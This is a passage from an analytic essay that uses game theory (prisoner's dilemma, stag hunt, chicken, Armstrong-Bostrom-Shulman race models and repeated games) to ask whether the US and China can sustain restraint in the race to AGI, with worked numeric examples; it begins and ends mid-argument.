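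Independent accidents of this kind cannot make the game chicken. The second program always adds slightly less risk than the first, because some of its accidents happen when the first has already caused one. For the game to be chicken, the second country to rush has to do disproportionate damage. A war would have this effect if it broke out only when both countries rushed, because neither had time to check what the other was doing.

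The same scheme covers the previous section's alternative cost rule, under which both countries suffer only if the winner accelerated. A country that accelerates alone wins three quarters of the time, so *c*₁ is 0.75*c*, and a second accelerating country adds 0.25*c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below about 2.7, a stag hunt between 2.7 and 8, and a case of dominant restraint above 8. The running example's three values of *c* give the same games under both rules. This is some reassurance about the fixed-cost model, which misleads mainly when the danger is very large.

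Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. Their appendix says that it requires the country on baseline to be more likely to win, and either a second prize larger than the first or a negative shared cost. Their payoffs imply narrower conditions. With a single shared cost *c*, a country prefers baseline against an accelerating rival only if *g* is negative, and prefers to accelerate against a rival on baseline only if *c* is lower than *g*, so *c* must be negative. If *x* exceeds one half and *B* exceeds *A*, *g* is the product of two negative terms, which makes it positive and chicken impossible.

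Their judgment is reasonable for their model, but it depends on the fixed cost. If the second country can add harm of its own, the game can be chicken even when speed helps a country win, first place is worth more than second and acceleration is harmful. Earlier work such as *A Theory of International AI Coordination* makes the larger point that the payoffs determine which coordination problem two rivals face. Roussel and colleagues also find four strategic worlds in their richer model.

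### Which game the race to AGI is

Cold War scholars had a similar debate. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. A state in a prisoner's dilemma does worst if it holds back alone, while a state in chicken does worst if neither side holds back. Which of these outcomes a government should fear more depends on whether *g* or *c*₂ − *c*₁ is larger.

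In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to examine what makes cooperation more likely. Governments can raise the value of cooperating, reduce what a state gains by exploiting its rival or loses by being exploited, and strengthen each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. In the race matrix, strengthening that expectation raises *q*, and the other measures change *g* or the shared costs.

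The present dispute is mostly about payoffs. Writers who reach opposite conclusions often use the same test and put different numbers into it.

#### The case that accelerating is dominant

*Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone", 2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. A company that slows down while its competitors accelerate loses customers, talent and capital, perhaps irreversibly. If all accelerate, all take more risk but none falls behind. The column concludes that accelerating is the dominant strategy, however strongly executives believe in the risks.

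That conclusion holds only if the harm a company expects to suffer itself is smaller than its gain from accelerating. The column offers a good reason to think so, since much of the risk falls on outsiders. A company may set *c* at 1 when the harm to society is 50. A national government has to count more of that harm, so companies can be in a prisoner's dilemma while countries are in a stag hunt.

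China-US Focus also describes relations between the two governments as a prisoner's dilemma, citing Washington's turn from regulation to speed. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma too, but one in which the dominant strategy is to sabotage the rival.

The most forceful arguments for accelerating concern the consequences of losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. He concluded that any arms control equilibrium would be extremely unstable, even if both governments took the safety risks seriously. In the model's terms, his position is that *A* − *B* is enormous and *x* is close to zero.

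The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that mutual restraint fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The post's own model, in which nobody gains or loses if neither side builds, shows what this figure assumes. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it keeps control and suffers a loss of *D* if it does not. With a probability *p* of losing control, building alone pays when

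(1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, or *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is as bad as victory is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of losing control reaches 50 percent, and Ash is roughly right. If losing control is nine times as bad, the game changes at 10 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 percent. One commenter on the post objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe is bad, for instance to a leader who hopes that superintelligence will prevent death from aging. That would mean a larger *W* in the same inequality.

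The threshold for *p* leaves out Ash's fear of losing, which affects how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. Suppose *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and *p* is 20 percent, so that mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If losing to a rival's controlled superintelligence has a payoff of −1, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff is −4, that figure rises to 67 percent. Fear of domination can therefore raise the required trust beyond what two hostile governments have.

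Advocates of racing often weaken their own claim of dominance. *Against racing to AGI* identifies four assumptions behind their view:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Control of AGI brings a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other state.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

If accelerating were dominant, the fourth assumption would be unnecessary, because a country would gain by accelerating even if its rival held back. Someone who says the United States must race *because* China is racing is describing a stag hunt with a low *q*. Evidence that China is holding back should then change that person's recommendation, though it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

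#### The case for a trust game

One argument for the stag hunt comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. The paper argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

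This breaks the matrix's assumption that *c* is independent of the prize. Suppose instead that the shared cost is a fixed share *k* of the gap between first and second place, so that *c* = *k*(*A* − *B*). The test for a prisoner's dilemma, *g* > *c*, becomes

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*(*A* − *B*), or 0.5 − *x* > *k*.

The prize cancels out, so when *x* is 0.25, the race is a stag hunt whenever *k* exceeds one quarter, whether the prize is 8 or 8,000. Katzke and Futerman's argument means that an advocate of racing cannot make the case by stressing the size of the prize alone, but it does not establish that *k* is that high.

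*Against racing to AGI* reaches the stag hunt in stages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that they attribute to advocates of racing and revise one outcome at a time:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risks are higher | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
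| Cooperation and deterrence reduce risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, racing is still *weakly* dominant, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that it is no longer dominant. It does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (both yield 3) and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0). The stag hunt therefore depends on the last step, which is the most open to challenge. Holding back does not by itself create safety agreements, so some of the increase from 3 to 5 depends on diplomacy that still has to succeed.

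They could have reached the same game with fewer assumptions. Their second step lowers the payoff only when both countries race, although a country that races alone also risks catastrophe. Taking one more point from the lone racer in the third row would leave it with 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The game would then be a stag hunt without assuming any benefits from cooperation.

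The numbers in these tables show only a ranking, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress. That is enough to identify the game but not to calculate a belief threshold. Taken literally, the numbers in the last row give a threshold of one third, but replacing the 5 with 3.1 raises it to 91 percent without changing the ranking. So a government could accept their whole argument and still not know whether it has enough trust to act on it.

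They also decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a second racing country adds enough to the chance of extinction, *c*₂ − *c*₁ exceeds *g* and restraint becomes the dominant strategy. Abraham and colleagues group *Against racing to AGI*, *The Manhattan Trap* and Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) together as work on when international cooperation is both desirable and stable.

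Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also favor the stag hunt, but they mostly describe a different prize. Their "stag" includes commercial gains and the prevention of mistakes such as reckless military use of AI. They reject chicken because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, citing DeepSeek's openly licensed models.

That is a good argument for a small gap between *A* and *B*, but it isn't enough to identify the game. A stag hunt depends on how players rank the outcomes, and a shareable technology could produce several rankings. Babic and Wong add that developers can exclude users, as OpenAI did when it cut off access from China. If the winner can exclude the loser from AGI, second place becomes worse and the gap widens again.

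Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest is a reason to race less. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race.

The analogy compares mutual restraint with mutual racing, but both sides prefer mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma too. It leaves open whether one runner would sprint after the other had agreed to stop. A second argument in the article is more relevant to stability. If a lead becomes more valuable as it grows, a small lead near a tie is worth little, which lowers *g* for two evenly matched countries. This argument is weaker if a brief lead is enough to start rapid self-improvement, because even a small advantage could then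 be decisive.

#### Chicken and dominant restraint

Kluth compares the AI race to chicken because if neither driver swerves, they crash, which could mean extinction. In the two-cost matrix, the comparison holds only if one racing country does modest harm and two do enormous harm. Most of the dangers Kluth describes don't fit that pattern. AI agents that attack other systems on their own, or that build more powerful successors, could cause a catastrophe even if only one country were racing. That would make *c*₁ large, and the game would then be a stag hunt or a case of dominant restraint. Chicken fits better if the main danger is a military crisis in which both governments refuse to back down. Kluth would like the two countries to move to a stag hunt, with the benefits of AI as the stag.

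Whether the race is a stag hunt or chicken matters for policy because visible American restraint would encourage China to hold back in a stag hunt but to accelerate in chicken. An adviser who recommends restraint to build trust should be able to explain why *c*₁ exceeds *g*.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This fits two of the four games. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state that is confident enough that the other will also show restraint, while in a game of dominant restraint it is rational whatever the other does. The difference matters for policy because restraint depends on reassurance, and therefore on some means of verification, only in the stag hunt.

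#### Disagreement about speed and danger

The chance *x* that a restrained country still wins gets less attention than the prize or the danger, although it affects *g* just as directly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, so part of China's speed comes from American progress. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from. Direct limits on development would reduce the American lead more than holding back models would but, on this analysis, would probably not eliminate it.

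If *x* were 0.45 for both countries instead of 0.25, *g* would fall from 2 to 0.4. Even a shared cost of 1 would then make the race a stag hunt, with a belief threshold of 40 percent. But the estimate covers only the United States, and a follower may not be able to slow down safely even if the leader can.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that anxiety about losing to China leads people to believe weak evidence of Chinese advantages. If so, their estimate of *x* may stay low whatever the measurements show. An official who claims that accelerating is dominant ought to be able to name the lead, or the level of danger, at which it would no longer be dominant.

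The two countries may also perceive different dangers. Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers think rapid AI self-improvement is still far off and worry more about political and social risks. American AI leaders are more alarmed, though Trump's public optimism about the technology suggests that the White House may not share their alarm.

Suppose one government believes that *c* is 5, the other believes that it is 1, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does. Knowing this, the more worried government expects −1 if it holds back and 1 if it accelerates, so it accelerates too. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though the more worried government would have kept to an agreement to hold back. Convincing it that the danger is even greater would change nothing, because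 mutual restraint could be stable only if the less worried government raised its estimate.

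## Adding unequal capabilities and incomplete information

The race matrix allows only two speeds, gives both countries even odds of winning when they choose the same speed, and assumes that each knows how strong the other is. None of these assumptions fits the United States and China well. One has more computing power than the other, neither can see everything in the other's laboratories, and either could reduce its safety testing a little without abandoning it. In a more flexible model, each competitor chooses a level of safety instead of choosing between baseline and accelerate, and more safety slows it down.

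### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, is the usual starting point. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed *capability* and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

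A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 minus its *enmity* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next team:

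leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8.

1. The leader tries a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard accepts defeat, it expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
2. To overtake, the laggard must make up the gap by setting its own safety just below 0.3. It would then win and expect almost 0.3, so it overtakes.
3. The leader has to lower its safety until overtaking stops being worthwhile. At 0.25, the laggard expects 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 from accepting defeat and slightly less than 0.05 from overtaking. It gives up.

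The leader wins with a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The same comparison gives the general formula. Overtaking is worth the leader's safety minus the gap, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − enmity) times the leader's safety. The two are equal when the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity.

Doubling the gap to 0.4, or halving enmity to 0.4, would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. With no gap, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. This result depends on the assumptions that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Both assumptions are open to challenge, and later models change them.

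Enmity is the easiest quantity for policy to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the losers also value. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls from 0.8 to about 0.44 under the paper's formula, and the leader in the worked case would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. The pledge has this effect only if the losers trust the winner to pay.

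### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solve their model under three assumptions about information, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They considered the first case close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

The average risk of disaster depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. If they vary widely, skill matters more to the result than cutting corners does. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

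| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to do it. Once a team learns that its own capability is low, it takes more risk in the hope of catching up. Making both capabilities public reduces the pressure to take risks when the teams are far apart, but increases it when they are close. The last two columns show that either effect can be larger.

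Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalize the model by letting luck affect who wins. Two states choose their safety levels as before, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The state with the better performance now has only a higher chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in performance)).

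Here exp is the exponential function, and *decisiveness* measures how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues solved.

The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much extra effort would help, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast the remaining work, and effort was much more likely to succeed.

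Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because corner-cutting buys a larger improvement in the odds. It also determines whether it is better to reveal capabilities. Revealing them has two opposing effects:

- States that discover they are far apart compete less. The laggard sees that cutting corners would probably not be enough, and the leader can afford to be careful.
- States that discover they are close cut safety sharply, because a small sacrifice could decide the race.

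When decisiveness is low, the calming effect prevails and public information is safer than private information. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the alarming effect can prevail. With an enmity of 0.9 and a highest possible capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information becomes safer once decisiveness rises above about 6. The ranking depends on decisiveness because closely matched states are the most sensitive to luck. As luck matters more, they quickly lose their reason to cut corners, while states that cannot see each other's capabilities respond more slowly.

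High decisiveness is not enough to justify secrecy, however. At those same values, the limiting formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public (second row of the table). In the third row, where enmity is moderate, the risk is 14 percentage points lower when capabilities are public, even though the race is as decisive as possible.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match each combination of information and gap with a historical case. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that rush. Disclosure had the opposite effect with the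 satellite Sputnik, also launched in 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were close, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear program and did not set off a race, while most states that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons have stayed out of one. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but one case for each prediction can't show how often they operate. The missile case also involved a bluff rather than silence.

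The model is also relevant to the dispute over who causes the harm. If a losing state can cause a disaster during its own tests, each state's caution protects everyone less, because the other may still have an accident, so both choose less safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises under all three information conditions as the loser's share of responsibility grows.

A government can also be transparent about its actions without revealing its capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. But when a firm has only moderate trust that its rival is willing to stop, faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting for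 the rival to stop first. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, although even faster detection restores it. A proposal for more transparency therefore has to specify what becomes visible and how quickly.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Two contributors to the Perry World House collection take opposite views of this problem. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that rivals are making progress but cannot tell how much. They may mistake a defensive project for an offensive one, or attack because they fear the rival will be stronger if they wait. Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar signs. Once AGI arrived, it might help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

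Miles Brundage considers the speed of competition dangerous in itself. Companies already cut corners, and he points out that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks for work that might once have been given months. As AI enters military systems, the same haste could lead to a war that escalates before people can intervene, or to a loss of control.

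Brundage and Kreps disagree less about transparency than about speed. Brundage also wants common standards and ways of checking that others follow them. Kreps admits that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. The collection's editors suggest that the answer depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, a government that follows Kreps's advice may achieve speed but not openness.

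The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu cannot settle this dispute because they leave out the danger Kreps fears most, that a state will start a war by misjudging a rival. The only disaster they include comes from the technology. They do qualify the claim that clarity is calming. Seeing each other clearly calms states that are far apart or whose race depends heavily on luck, but it may make two close rivals in a decisive race more reckless. Brundage's account of AI progress, in which computing power and data matter more than ingenious ideas, suggests a fairly decisive race.

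Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timelines, which affects how much risk haste could avoid. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave much less ambiguity to avoid by hurrying. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of ambiguity carries a 2 percent chance of war. Shortening the period from ten years to five would lower the total chance of war from 18.3 to 9.6 percent, so haste would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 9 percentage points of other risk. If the period would have lasted only three years, halving it would lower the chance of war by only about 3 points.

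### Leaders and laggards

A gap in capability also changes what each side gains by going faster. The running example can show this with one addition, which is not part of the RAND model. Let the leader win 75 percent of the time when both countries choose the same speed. In the original example, accelerating alone changes a country's odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so let it triple the odds here too. The leader then wins 90 percent of the time if it alone accelerates, and 50 percent if only the laggard does. With 8 points between first and second place, the gains from accelerating, before the shared cost, are:

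| | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 1.2 | 2 |
| **Laggard** | 2 | 1.2 |

At a shared cost of 1.5, the leader would keep to mutual restraint, because accelerating would gain it only 1.2. The laggard would accelerate, because it would gain 2, which is 0.5 more than the cost. The leader expects this and accelerates as well. An agreement would therefore need to give the laggard something worth more than 0.5 that it would lose by accelerating. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a bargain of this general type, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

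In this example, both countries still have to act at once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait while they gradually learn about a technology. Chance determines how quickly each one advances. In every period, a state may wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it knows enough, it may instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version offers better odds of victory but a higher risk of an accident that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

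The laggard deploys early when enmity is high and its less advanced technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise, it waits until it has caught up. Under the conditions for which Stafford and colleagues prove the result, the decision depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the weaker technology. A bitter rival with poor technology may therefore be as dangerous as a milder rival with better technology. But if either quantity is too low, raising the other will not make the laggard deploy early.

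Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues an exact tie is the most dangerous position. A tie can be safer because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better. When enmity or the laggard's capability is lower, catching up increases the danger, because a state that was waiting now joins the race. A government deciding whether to restrict a rival's access to technology would need to know which of these situations it was in, because restrictions could make the rival give up if they left it far behind, but could make it desperate if they left it only slightly behind.

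Making a technology safer can also backfire if states respond by using it more recklessly, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls *risk compensation*. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions when the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, there is one in which the leader also waits until the laggard catches up, and both then deploy only the better-understood version. Research that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A reduction from 16 to 5 percent would not have this effect, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions at 16 percent.

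An experiment gives some support to the idea of a desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The 338 participants appeared to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. These findings were exploratory, made after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. An unsafe choice also endangered only the person who made it.

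### Four strategic worlds

The model by Roussel and colleagues combines the leader's advantage with the possibility that catastrophe is far worse than defeat. Its two states, the *frontrunner* and the *laggard*, each choose to pause or race toward artificial superintelligence. Only a racing state that wins can cause a catastrophe, and the researchers base its 15 percent chance of doing so on surveys of experts. Four quantities determine what the states do:

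- The *capability gap* is the frontrunner's lead.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, when a safe second place is as good as first, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of losing control* is how bad a catastrophe is, measured against a safe victory worth 1. A cost of 3 means three times as bad as victory is good.
- *Technological uncertainty* is meant to represent doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

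In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, technological uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, and 0.2 to 5. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a lead less valuable.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four worlds:

- In *Preemption*, both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In *Trust*, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
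- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.

The appendix gives formulas for the costs at which each state changes its choice. Applying them to an even match and to a capability gap of 0.2 gives the following boundaries, where every number is a cost of losing control:

| Setting | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
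| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | Preemption below 1.6, Trust up to 8.9, then Safe Harmony | Preemption below 1.4, Subversion up to 3.6, then Safe Harmony |
| Winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.2 | Preemption below 0.8, Trust up to 2.2, then Safe Harmony | Preemption below 0.7, Subversion up to 1.6, then Safe Harmony |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | Preemption below 0.8, Trust up to 5.9, then Safe Harmony | Preemption below 0.6, Subversion up to 2.2, then Safe Harmony |

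More uncertainty makes pausing attractive at a lower cost, because the extra speed from racing is less likely to decide the result. Reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect, since the loser keeps more. For evenly matched states, doubling the uncertainty does much more to bring about Safe Harmony than reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7. The two changes are almost equally effective at ending Preemption, but if only the winner's advantage has changed, the states still have to trust each other over a wide range of costs after Preemption ends.

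The symmetric matrix could not produce Subversion. In the first setting, the gap is 0.2 and the cost of losing control is 2. If both states race, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, the frontrunner wins 62 percent of the time, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent because only a victory by the laggard is dangerous. Pausing raises the frontrunner's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.51, so it pauses even though it knows that the laggard will race. The laggard races because it expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing.

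A leader that fears the technology may therefore have good reason to slow down alone, but only if its lead is large enough to survive the pause. If the states are evenly matched in the same setting, with the same cost of 2, pausing while the rival races lowers a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, and racing is the better reply.

These results also help explain the pessimism of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model rates a disaster at 0, the same as losing to a bitter rival. This amounts to setting the cost of losing control at zero, and at that cost evenly matched states are in Preemption in all three settings. The model is therefore unsuitable for officials who think extinction would be much worse than defeat.

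Governments' choices depend on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost has been rising since 2023, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit and the creation of national safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern among experts and officials, but not necessarily among the leaders who would order a pause. The model also gives both states the same cost. If the frontrunner feared catastrophe more than the laggard did, Subversion could persist at a level of alarm that would have persuaded both to pause if they had shared it.

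## Adding time and the arrival date of AGI

Most of the models so far treat the race as a single decision, but governments can revise their AI policies every year. Repetition can make cooperation possible when it would not be in a single encounter. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. If both players care enough about the future and neither knows which round will be the last, that threat can keep them both cooperating. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*.

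The threat of punishment fails if both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat in it. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, cheating in the round before goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called *backward induction*, and it implies that two rational players cheat in every round.

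The race to AGI fits neither case. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, as in the hopeful version, but its arrival ends the game. A country that cheats in the round when it arrives therefore faces no later punishment. That round also matters far more than any other, because it is when the countries receive the prize and suffer the shared harm.

### A repeated race that ends with AGI

Abraham and colleagues extend their matrix to a game with repeated rounds. In each round, each country chooses baseline or accelerate. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive and they play again. With probability 1 − *p*, it arrives, each country receives its payoff from the one-shot matrix, and the game ends. On average, AGI arrives in round 1/(1 − *p*), which is the second round when *p* is 0.5 and the fourth when *p* is 0.75.

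A round without AGI still produces something, such as better commercial AI. A country's *interim return* from such a round depends on both countries' choices:

| | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | *C* | *E* |
| **Accelerate** | *F* | *D* |

Suppose that each country keeps the same strategy until AGI arrives. There are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds without AGI on average, so a country's long-run payoff is

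payoff when AGI arrives + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × interim return.

Against a rival on baseline, accelerating changes the final payoff by *g* − *c*, as before, and each interim return by *F* − *C*. Mutual baseline is therefore an equilibrium when

(1 − *p*)(*g* − *c*) < *p*(*C* − *F*).

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating if AGI arrives in this round, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is what the country loses by accelerating if AGI does not arrive in this round, weighted by the chance that it does not.

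Two cases with *g* = 2 show how the arrival date matters. In one, *c* is 1 and *C* − *F* is 0.5. The final game rewards acceleration, but hurrying costs a country half a point in every earlier round, perhaps because rushed products fail and drive customers away. In the other, *c* is 3 and *F* − *C* is 0.5. Here the final game punishes acceleration, but the faster country wins markets along the way. With *C* set at 1 in both cases, a country facing a restrained rival expects:

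| *p* | Expected arrival | Baseline (either case) | Accelerate, *c* = 1 and *F* = 0.5 | Accelerate, *c* = 3 and *F* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Round 2 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 2/3 | Round 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | Round 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

When *c* is 1, restraint holds only if *p* exceeds two thirds, which means AGI is more than three rounds away on average. When *c* is 3, restraint holds only if *p* is below two thirds. Short timelines give more weight to the final game, so they favor racing if that game is a prisoner's dilemma and holding back if it is a stag hunt. An official who argues that the United States must race because AGI is close therefore assumes that the final game is a prisoner's dilemma.

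Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier. Their inequality supports this only when *C* − *F* is greater than *c* − *g*, meaning that a country loses more by accelerating alone in an interim round than in the round when AGI arrives. The inequality also applies only to a country whose rival is holding back. If *D* is at least as large as *E*, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at every *p*, and the countries still have to trust each other.

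In this model, acceleration affects who reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives. Changing only the assumption about timing would produce odd results. Suppose that *c* = 1, *C* = 1, *F* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.75. A country that accelerates alone expects 7 + 3 × 1.5 = 11.5, compared with 9 from mutual restraint. If its acceleration lowered *p* to 0.5, there would be one interim round on average instead of three, and it would expect 7 + 1.5 = 8.5. Restraint would then be better, but only because it prolongs the interim returns and AGI in the model is worth as much in round 100 as in round 1. An analyst who lets acceleration bring AGI closer should therefore also discount later payoffs.

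### Punishing a country that accelerates

Countries can also respond to what their rival has done. Under a *grim trigger*, both stay on baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives.

Take *c* = 1, *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5, *E* = 0 and *F* = 1.5. Accelerating alone now pays better both before AGI arrives and when it does, so fixed strategies cannot sustain restraint at any *p*. A grim trigger can. At *p* = 0.6, the calculation for a country thinking of cheating is:

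1. There is a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives in this round, in which case cheating gains *g* − *c* = 1. Otherwise it gains *F* − *C* = 0.5. The expected gain is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
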